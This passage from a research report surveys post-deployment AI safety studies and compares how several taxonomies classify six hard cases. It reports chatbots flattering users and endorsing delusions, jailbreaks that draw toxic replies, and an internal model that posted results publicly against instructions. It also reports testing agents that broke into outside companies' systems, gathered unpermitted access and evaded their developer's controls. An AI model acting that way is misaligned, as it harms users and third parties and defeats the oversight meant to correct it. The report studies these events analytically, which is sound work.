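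*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a later study, came closer to measuring harm. It examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for three ways in which a chatbot might disempower someone: distorting their beliefs about reality, making moral judgements on their behalf, or taking over decisions that should reflect their own values. A model rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

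Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe risk, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development. Users gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average, so training a model on such ratings could make the problem worse.

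Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person's values are or what the person did next. In 0.048 per cent of conversations they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. They consider this a lower bound, since few people return to a chatbot to report that it misled them. The ratings are also less precise than a figure like 0.048 per cent suggests. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

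### What outsiders learn from conversations that users share

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free online access to two chatbots that ran on OpenAI's models. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree that the researchers could collect and publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the project collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. The researchers removed names, phone numbers and other identifying details before publishing the conversations.

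Two automatic filters checked the conversations for toxic content. At least one flagged 10.46 per cent of users' messages and 6.58 per cent of the chatbot's replies. The filters often disagreed, and only 3.73 per cent of users' messages were flagged by both. When the researchers checked examples by hand, most of the messages flagged by only one filter were toxic, so a developer that relies on a single filter will probably miss much of the toxic content. Zhao and colleagues also traced popular jailbreaks to prompts circulating on social media. The most effective one got a toxic reply 71 per cent of the time.

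People who choose a free, anonymous chatbot may want different things from those who sign up for a developer's own service. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, 62 per cent were requests for help with writing, including creative writing, and 7 per cent were about coding, whereas coding was the most common use on Claude.ai. The rate of toxic messages in WildChat is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on ChatGPT.

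WildChat is also getting old. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) looked for failures in 100,000 of its conversations, all from May 2024 or earlier. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied how people's use of Microsoft's Bing Copilot changed over time. The Copilot records had to stay private, so the researchers repeated the analysis on a larger version of WildChat. That version runs to July 2025, but they used only conversations from before September 2024 because later traffic had huge spikes that did not look like ordinary conversation.

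Outsiders can get newer records by asking users for them. Under the European Union's data protection law, people can request the personal data a company holds about them. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers, who used this right to request their data and then donated it.

Volunteers may differ from other users, and researchers have started to measure by how much. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) followed 767 established ChatGPT users whose activity the researchers had already measured. The 425 who agreed to donate further records, about their work on a research platform, had used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who did not. This similarity is reassuring, but all 767 had already agreed to take part in research. Among the donors who were asked, about three-quarters used another chatbot more than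 once a month, so one company's records would show only part of their AI use.

*Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) reports a Swiss experiment in which 91.7 per cent of 205 participants agreed to donate their conversations with a chatbot. Neither a label explaining how researchers would use the data nor a page of detailed consent settings changed the rate, although people used the settings to limit what they shared and for how long. The participants had held these conversations for the study, and people would be more reluctant to donate years of private ChatGPT history.

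### Experiments and surveys with users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined conversation records with an experiment. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on over three million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, affection or dependence. They paid particular attention to about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among these users, most showed any given sign rarely or never, but a small group showed some signs in more than half of their conversations.

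Records alone could not show whether ChatGPT was affecting these users. OpenAI did not know enough about their lives, and the researchers thought it would be wrong to experiment on customers' emotions without consent. They therefore recruited 2,539 people for a 28-day trial, and 981 completed it. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine groups.

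By the end of the study, participants were less lonely on average but also socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of emotional dependence. After adjustment for time spent, people in the two voice groups did better than those who used text.

The random assignment supports conclusions about voice and topics, but not about ChatGPT as a whole, because every group used it. Participants might have become less lonely in those four weeks anyway. They also chose how long to use it beyond five minutes, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) uses the same trial to argue that ordinary use can gradually shift people towards AI for emotional support, even if they never wanted a companion. The trial had no group without a chatbot, which weakens that argument too.

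Outsiders can follow users for longer without a company's help. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the many users who dropped out, but they could not assign people to have a companion, so something else in users' lives may explain part of the result.

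It is also unclear how to measure dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing scales did not match young adults' own reports of whether they depended on AI. Frequency of use seemed to indicate dependence better than session length. The OpenAI and MIT trial compared participants by total time, which may therefore miss someone who briefly consults a chatbot before every decision.

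### Reports of harm and evidence from clinics

Averages over millions of users reveal little about the worst cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the full chat histories, 391,562 messages in total, of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from a chatbot. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news reports. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples and listed 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. A language model then checked every message against the list, and it agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another.

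More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2 per cent misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, though people already in love with a chatbot may talk to it for longer.

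The sample cannot show how often any of this happens, because the researchers sought out people who had come to harm and left out histories without signs of delusion. In the Anthropic study, Sharma and colleagues could estimate how common distorted beliefs were, but they analysed one conversation at a time and could not follow a person whose delusion grew over months. A company could combine the two approaches by following consenting users across conversations.

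Clinics can supply evidence that chat histories lack, such as a diagnosis. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have played a harmful role in their mental health. They also cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a generative chatbot than on a waiting list. These results could both be right, because the trial tested a product built for treatment, while the case notes record what patients had been using on their own.

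### Audits of live products

An audit tests a product that people already use, without studying its users. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) entered a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what their web pages sent to other companies. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identifier to advertising, analytics or social media services. Three sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what visitors did on a page.

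No test of the model could reveal this harm, because it comes from code on the website. The method captures only what leaves the user's browser, so it would not detect a company passing on conversations from its own servers.

Audits can also examine what a chatbot says. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) used scripted conversations, with no patients involved, to test whether a chatbot keeps suggesting help after a user mentions suicidal thoughts and refuses a suggestion to seek it.

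Researchers can improve on scripted conversations by starting from real ones. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how the companion apps Replika and Character.AI respond to vulnerable users. The researchers collected 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after removing short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real life. Because users had chosen which transcripts to share, the researchers also included conversations from a controlled study.

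### Whether the gap has narrowed

The count by Strauss and colleagues ended in March 2025, and there is no later figure to compare with their 4 per cent for companies. The studies above show that research has begun to appear in one of the empty areas, addiction to chatbots and relationships with them. Since March 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and several outside groups have published studies on dependence, companionship or delusion, some with large samples.

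Other areas have changed less visibly. Nearly all the medical studies here are about mental health, with little on diagnosis or treatment in hospitals. None of the studies is mainly about finance, although Sharma and colleagues found users who let Claude direct their financial decisions. Anthropic used Clio to help look for political misuse before the 2024 American elections, and most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning that broke its rules. This is evidence of what people tried to do with Claude, but it does not show whether anyone was persuaded.

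Repeating the original keyword search would not be enough to show whether the share of research on systems in use has changed. Of the four company studies of usage records described above, only *Who's in Charge?* has one of the listed search terms ("sycophantic") in its title or abstract. The search would miss Clio, *Values in the Wild*, and the OpenAI and MIT study of emotional use. Any new count would also need a new total, because research on training and testing has grown too, so the number of papers on systems in use could have risen while their share stayed the same.

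### Tiered access to company data

Strauss and colleagues want outsiders to have regular access to the records that companies now keep to themselves. Their model is the disclosure of trades in financial markets. For high-risk uses of AI, a company would provide a secure connection to three kinds of data:

- logs of events, with enough random noise added that they reveal almost nothing about any one person (a method called differential privacy)
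- traces of what the system did, including its inputs, outputs and intermediate steps
- details of the model, such as its version, training methods and known limitations

With all three, a researcher could trace a change in behaviour to a particular model version. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more after signing confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Strauss and colleagues argue that this is technically feasible because companies already use standard tools to record and monitor their systems.

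They also propose safe harbours, legal protections for companies that share data and for researchers who use it in good faith. Without them, a company that shares data might be giving evidence to people who want to sue it, and a researcher who tests a product for faults might face legal action.

Privacy is the most serious objection. Differential privacy works well for counts, such as the number of users who mention self-harm, but a conversation is not much use once noise has been added to it. Tamkin and colleagues found it difficult to apply such formal guarantees even to Clio's summaries, and relied on several imperfect checks instead. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from such summaries. Traces would be riskier because they contain what people actually wrote. A secure facility where researchers can analyse records but not copy them would reduce the risk. Asking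 users for consent would also reduce it, but would make the sample less representative.

Trade secrets are easier to deal with. Usage data can reveal information about a company's customers to competitors. Tamkin and colleagues give this as one reason companies withhold the data even when publishing it would serve the public. Limited samples and confidentiality agreements would protect most of this information. But an agreement that stops an auditor from revealing customer numbers could also stop the auditor from publishing a finding about harm, so its terms would have to protect the numbers while allowing such findings to be published.

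Strauss and colleagues compare their proposal on liability to the rules that require American banks to report suspicious transactions. The law protects banks that report in good faith and penalises those that fail to report. But the reports go to a government agency, and banks may not reveal that they exist, so the comparison supports access for regulators better than access for academics. A safe harbour would also need to be narrow. It could reasonably protect a company from being sued for sharing records, but if it also covered the harm that the records revealed, injured users could not claim compensation from the company.

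### New commitments and duties

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI (September 2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* that Anthropic had committed to this and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to match it. Neither commitment opens usage records to researchers in general, but embedded evaluators could study internal deployment, which outsiders can hardly see. They will add to research on everyday use only if the companies let them examine usage records and publish what they find.

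The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after they reach the market and report serious incidents to the authorities. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Under a separate rule, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have had to report serious incidents to public authorities since August 2025. Researchers would benefit if the authorities published the reports in enough detail to show what went wrong, and if companies used similar definitions of an incident.

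### Correcting a system after release

Someone also has to act on what the monitoring finds. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, described how a developer could respond when a model turns out to be dangerous after release. Tests may have missed the danger, or users may have created it by connecting the model to new tools. Their main options are:

- restricting users, for example by banning an account or serving only approved customers
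- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing or restricting a capability, for example by filtering its outputs
- forbidding certain uses, such as high-stakes ones
- shutting the model down

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their procedure from cybersecurity. A company decides in advance what would trigger each response and who has the authority to order it. It then monitors the model, carries out a response when necessary, and then repairs the model and restores service.

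In one of their invented scenarios, a company lets customers send more prompts per hour. This makes it practical to run the model as an autonomous agent. Journalists then discover that somebody is using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, who could be harmed by a sudden loss of service. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the culprits and adding new safeguards.

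The preparation matters because a model gets harder to correct the longer it is in use. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when hardly anyone depended on either. Shutting down a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could cause deaths, and customers might move to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want companies to agree on common standards and to warn customers in their contracts of possible restrictions. They acknowledge that the approach does not work for open-weight models.

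*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats these corrections as one layer of defence, for problems that pre-release checks miss. Much of the work, including the contracts and triggers, still has to happen before release. The 2023 paper also relies on invented scenarios and past examples instead of usage records. If papers are classified by when the safeguard acts, it is clearly post-deployment research, but a count of papers with data from deployed systems would leave it out.

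Researchers could do more to find out whether corrections work. WildChat contains an accidental example. In April and May 2023, its chatbots produced toxic messages at a higher rate than its users did. The chatbots' rate then dropped sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's model update on 27 June. They could see the drop because they were already collecting conversations before the update. An outsider who started collecting only after hearing about a correction would have no earlier data for comparison.

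## Six hard examples sorted under each scheme

Plans for correcting a released model are not the only research whose stage depends on what the label describes. Putting the same six items through several taxonomies shows how much this matters. The comparison below uses the MIT timing codes, the four areas of Hendrycks and colleagues, the 11 categories of Delaney and colleagues, the eight of Strauss and colleagues, and the three areas of the 2025 Singapore Consensus. The items are deliberately awkward:

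- Sycophancy training: researchers change a model's training so that it flatters users less, and test the result only on a benchmark.
- Capability test: before release, a developer tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.
- Usage records: a company searches its released assistant's conversations for signs of misuse.
- Internal model: staff use a model that the developer has not released, and the developer reports what went wrong.
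- Test agents: AI agents under evaluation break into a real company's systems, and investigators study why.
- Altered open weights: people download a model and remove its refusals, and researchers look for training methods that would make this harder.

The internal model and the test agents are real cases that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, and the other four are common types of study. The MIT codes apply to risks, so the MIT column shows when the harm would occur. None of the compilers has sorted these items, and the placements are this report's own application of the published definitions. A careful reader could reasonably move several. The placements follow each scheme's limits on subject but not its limits on dates and companies.

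| Item | MIT timing code | Hendrycks and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues | Strauss and colleagues | Singapore 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy training | Post-deployment | Alignment | Enhancing human feedback | Alignment (pre-deployment) | Development |
| Capability test | Post-deployment | Monitoring | Safety evaluations | Testing and evaluation | Risk assessment |
| Usage records | Post-deployment | Monitoring | Out of scope | Post-deployment risks, or privacy and security | Control, or risk assessment |
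| Internal model | Pre-deployment | Monitoring | Controlling untrusted AIs | Multi-agent and agentic safety | Control |
| Test agents | Pre-deployment | Alignment | Multi-agent safety | Multi-agent and agentic safety | Risk assessment, or control |
| Altered open weights | Post-deployment | Robustness | Robustness | Privacy and security | Development |

Only the MIT codes assign a stage to every item. Hendrycks and colleagues' monitoring area includes a capability test before release, a search of public conversations, and the oversight of a model that only staff use. Counting all monitoring as post-deployment research would therefore misclassify the capability test, and possibly the oversight of the internal model.

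### Harm in use, remedy in training

The MIT codes classify the sycophancy item as post-deployment because the harm comes when a user believes a flattering answer. The other four schemes classify it by its remedy, a change in training. Song and colleagues, for example, attribute such flattery to a badly specified goal, which is a development problem.

Under Strauss and colleagues' scheme, a sycophancy paper could count as post-deployment work or not, since their post-deployment category names sycophancy but their language model put several such papers in other categories. One sycophancy paper they list found that models favour well-written, agreeable answers over better ones. It traced this to human feedback, because people and the models that score answers during training can both rate convincing flattery above the truth. Because the paper is about how training goes wrong, it fits naturally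 under alignment, even if the flattery reaches users much later.

None of these labels describes the evidence. If the researchers had also tested the retrained model with thousands of real users, the paper's labels would probably all be the same, even though that study would show whether the change helps people, which a benchmark alone cannot do.

With the capability test, the harm would again come after release, when somebody used the model to make a weapon. A source that described the dangerous ability but no use of it might get the MIT code "other", as nearly half of the entries on dangerous capabilities did. Delaney and colleagues define safety evaluations partly by their role in deciding whether a system is safe enough to deploy or keep training. The other research schemes mostly describe the kind of work, regardless of when it is done. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave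 bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, a fault researchers discovered only after its release. A test that finds such a fault in a released product still counts as risk assessment and as testing and evaluation.

Even a "field test" can take place before deployment. Song and colleagues use the term for uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. A developer can run one with volunteers before anyone else has access to the model.

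With open weights, the harm and the remedy are furthest apart in time, because the developer may have no way to intervene after release. Researchers imitate an attacker by fine-tuning the model on harmful data, then change its training to make the attack less effective. According to Song and colleagues, attackers can often undo existing defences with a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. The paper would go under development because its safeguard acts during training. A paper on tracing altered copies already in circulation would respond to the same harm, but it would go under control in the 2025 Singapore list and societal resilience in the 2026 edition.

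"Robustness" describes a property of the model and "privacy and security" describes a threat to it, so the disagreement between the two labels has nothing to do with stage. If the method removed dangerous knowledge from the model, Delaney and colleagues could also classify it as unlearning.

### When everything happens in use

Delaney and colleagues excluded research on deployed systems from the start, so their scheme has no category for the usage records. The records should otherwise be the easiest item to sort, because the misuse happens in a released product, the company responds by banning accounts, and the evidence comes from real conversations.

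Anthropic's paper on Clio, its tool for analysing conversations, fits a post-deployment category in Strauss and colleagues' scheme, but it might still end up elsewhere if each paper gets only one label. Its title includes the term "privacy-preserving", and the scheme's definition of privacy and security includes developing privacy-preserving methods. A language model given only the title and abstract could easily choose that category. The post-deployment total would then omit one of the clearest examples of research on a system in use.

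The Singapore list could place the study under risk assessment, control or both, as it does with Anthropic's Economic Index.

### A model that only its developer used

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work unsupervised for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

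OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the model's work as a whole, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor and restored limited access.

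OpenAI does not report serious harm to anyone outside the company, but some of the effects spread beyond it. In one internal evaluation, the model published its results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI withdrew the post quickly, but several people had already seen it and used the results in their own work.

The post is good evidence that internal use can expose faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the new safeguards work, because OpenAI gives no detection rate and bases its claim of no serious circumvention since then on its own monitoring. OpenAI published the post on 20 July 2026, the same day its staff connected other agents' activity to the break-in at Hugging Face.

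The schemes disagree about this case mainly because they define deployment differently. OpenAI calls the internal use a deployment and contrasts it with "pre-deployment" testing. The MIT team's full definition requires use by people other than the developer, which makes the risk pre-deployment. But the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, the public web page for the database, defines post-deployment only as after a model "has been trained and deployed". Coders were also supposed to follow the wording of their sources, so a coder who read OpenAI's post could reasonably have chosen post-deployment.

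Strauss and colleagues limit their post-deployment category to products in the marketplace, which excludes internal use. The example fits their category for agents, which can include an autonomous model at any stage. It also fits Delaney and colleagues' control category, because the new monitor can pause the model. Whether the monitor counts as control in the Singapore list can again depend on whether use by staff is deployment.

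### Agents that caused harm during testing

In the Hugging Face case, the models were at an earlier stage but did more damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that several models were in internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, with weaker safeguards than the company's released products. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also entered a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. The breach did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

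Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so their report is better evidence about the attack than about what came before it.

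This harm was pre-deployment by the MIT definition, because nobody was using the research model as a product and its agents were supposed to be working in isolation. Hugging Face was still harmed, so a pre-deployment label doesn't indicate whether outsiders were safe. OpenAI acknowledges in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

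The remaining disagreements are about which part of the event a label describes. Three of Delaney and colleagues' categories plausibly fit: multi-agent safety, because the agents worked together; power-seeking, because they collected access they had no permission to use; and control, because OpenAI failed to contain them. In 2024 these categories had three papers in total, all on power-seeking. Giving the investigation a single label would have left at least one of multi-agent safety and control empty, although the case bears on both.

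The two main reports also fit different areas of the Singapore list. The questions Wijk and her co-investigators asked about why agents evaded their developer's controls belong under risk assessment, and OpenAI's plans for better containment and monitoring belong under control.

Part of the failure was organisational. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company says that one of its teams saw some of the behaviour in late May, but that the leaders handling a security incident in early July did not understand its significance. Song and colleagues cover this problem in their work on system safety, which includes whether worrying findings reach senior managers. Among the other schemes, only Strauss and colleagues' policy and governance category, which includes institutional governance,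 comes close to covering it.

The case also shows that a safeguard is not tied to one stage. OpenAI (2026) claims in hindsight that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If that is right, using them during the evaluation could have limited a pre-deployment harm, even though most people would call them a post-deployment safeguard.

### Three stage labels for each paper

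One remedy is to give each paper three separate labels, for when the harm arises, when the safeguard acts and where the evidence comes from. The table applies this to the six items, with internal use as a separate stage. "Public use" includes use of downloaded models.

| Item | Harm | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy training | Public use | Before use | Laboratory |
| Capability test | Public use | Before use | Laboratory |
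| Usage records | Public use | Public use | Public use |
| Internal model | Internal use | Before use and internal use | Internal use |
| Test agents | Before use | Before use | Laboratory, with effects on real systems |
| Altered open weights | Public use | Before use | Laboratory |

Four of the six items concern harm in public use, but only one has a safeguard that acts during public use, and only one has evidence from it. If internal use also counts as deployment, the totals rise to five, two and two. The examples were hand-picked, so these totals can't be generalized to the whole field, but they show that two reasonable counts of the same items can differ by a factor of four.

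Separate labels for harms and safeguards resolve the dispute about sycophancy training. The MIT code describes the harm and the alignment label describes the safeguard, so both are correct. The same applies to the capability test and the altered weights.

With these labels, Strauss and colleagues could also test their complaint more precisely, by counting the papers that address harm in public use without any evidence from public use. Three of the six items fit that description. A high share across the field would support their view that researchers study deployment harms mainly in the laboratory, and no one would have to decide whether alignment is "really" pre-deployment research.

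Stage labels cannot settle disagreements about a paper's subject, such as whether the Hugging Face investigation is about groups of agents or about control. They also cannot restore papers that a study excluded before sorting began.

### What the labels would cost

The first drawback is the extra reading, because many abstracts do not mention when a safeguard would act or whether the data came from real users. Missing abstracts are a small problem, since Strauss and colleagues lacked only 92. In the same study, two language models sorted testing papers by stage and left many unclassified, even though each paper needed only one label.

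Each added question also reduces the share of abstracts that are clear on every question. If a quarter of abstracts were unclear on each of the three questions, independently of one another, only 42 per cent would be clear on all three. The compilers could read full papers instead. If two readers each spent a quarter of an hour on every paper, the 383 company papers in the 2025 count would take about 190 hours in total, or nearly five working weeks for one person. A research team could manage that, but it would need to sample from the more than 55,000 papers in the largest conference counts.

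Coders would also disagree more often. If two people agree on each label 90 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three for only 73 per cent of papers. Real agreement could be lower. Silva and Oduro's two language models agreed only moderately when they judged whether safety or ethics was important enough in a paper. Compilers would have to publish the rate of agreement for each label, because high agreement on evidence could hide low agreement on harm.

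The harm label will probably be the hardest to apply. A paper on a general training method may mention five possible harms in its introduction and study none of them. The safeguard label needs a "none" option, because some papers propose no safeguard. The evidence label should be easier to apply, because a competent paper has to describe its data. A compiler who can use only one label should choose the evidence label, because it comes closest to showing whether researchers have studied a system in use.

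Three sets of totals would also make it easier for people to quote only the one that suits them. A company could advertise the number of its papers on harms in public use, while a critic could quote only the number with evidence from public use. Publishing the full combinations would make this easier to spot but wouldn't prevent it.

### Where internal use begins

A separate value for internal use lets readers group those papers with either pre-deployment or post-deployment work, but coders still need to know where testing ends and internal use begins. A workable rule is that internal use begins when staff rely on a model's output for something other than learning about the model. Using the model to work on a mathematical problem that people want solved would count as internal use, but running a benchmark to measure the model would be testing.

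This rule puts the Hugging Face break-in under testing. It also splits up the failures in OpenAI's account of its internal model. The unwanted public post came from an evaluation, so it counts as testing, even though OpenAI includes it in what it learned from internal use. The rule will be harder to apply when staff test and use a model at the same time, for example by giving it useful work partly to see how it behaves. A coder who cannot separate the two should record both.

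Coders should also go by what people did with the model rather than what the developer called that use. Otherwise, a company could call six months of use by its staff "testing" and move every resulting harm to an earlier stage. This would depart from the MIT team's practice of following the source's wording, and coders would sometimes have to infer facts that a company has not disclosed.

The three labels should come with a record of who was harmed. Otherwise, the Hugging Face case, in which an outside company was harmed during testing, would get the same harm label as a case in which a model damaged only its own test environment.
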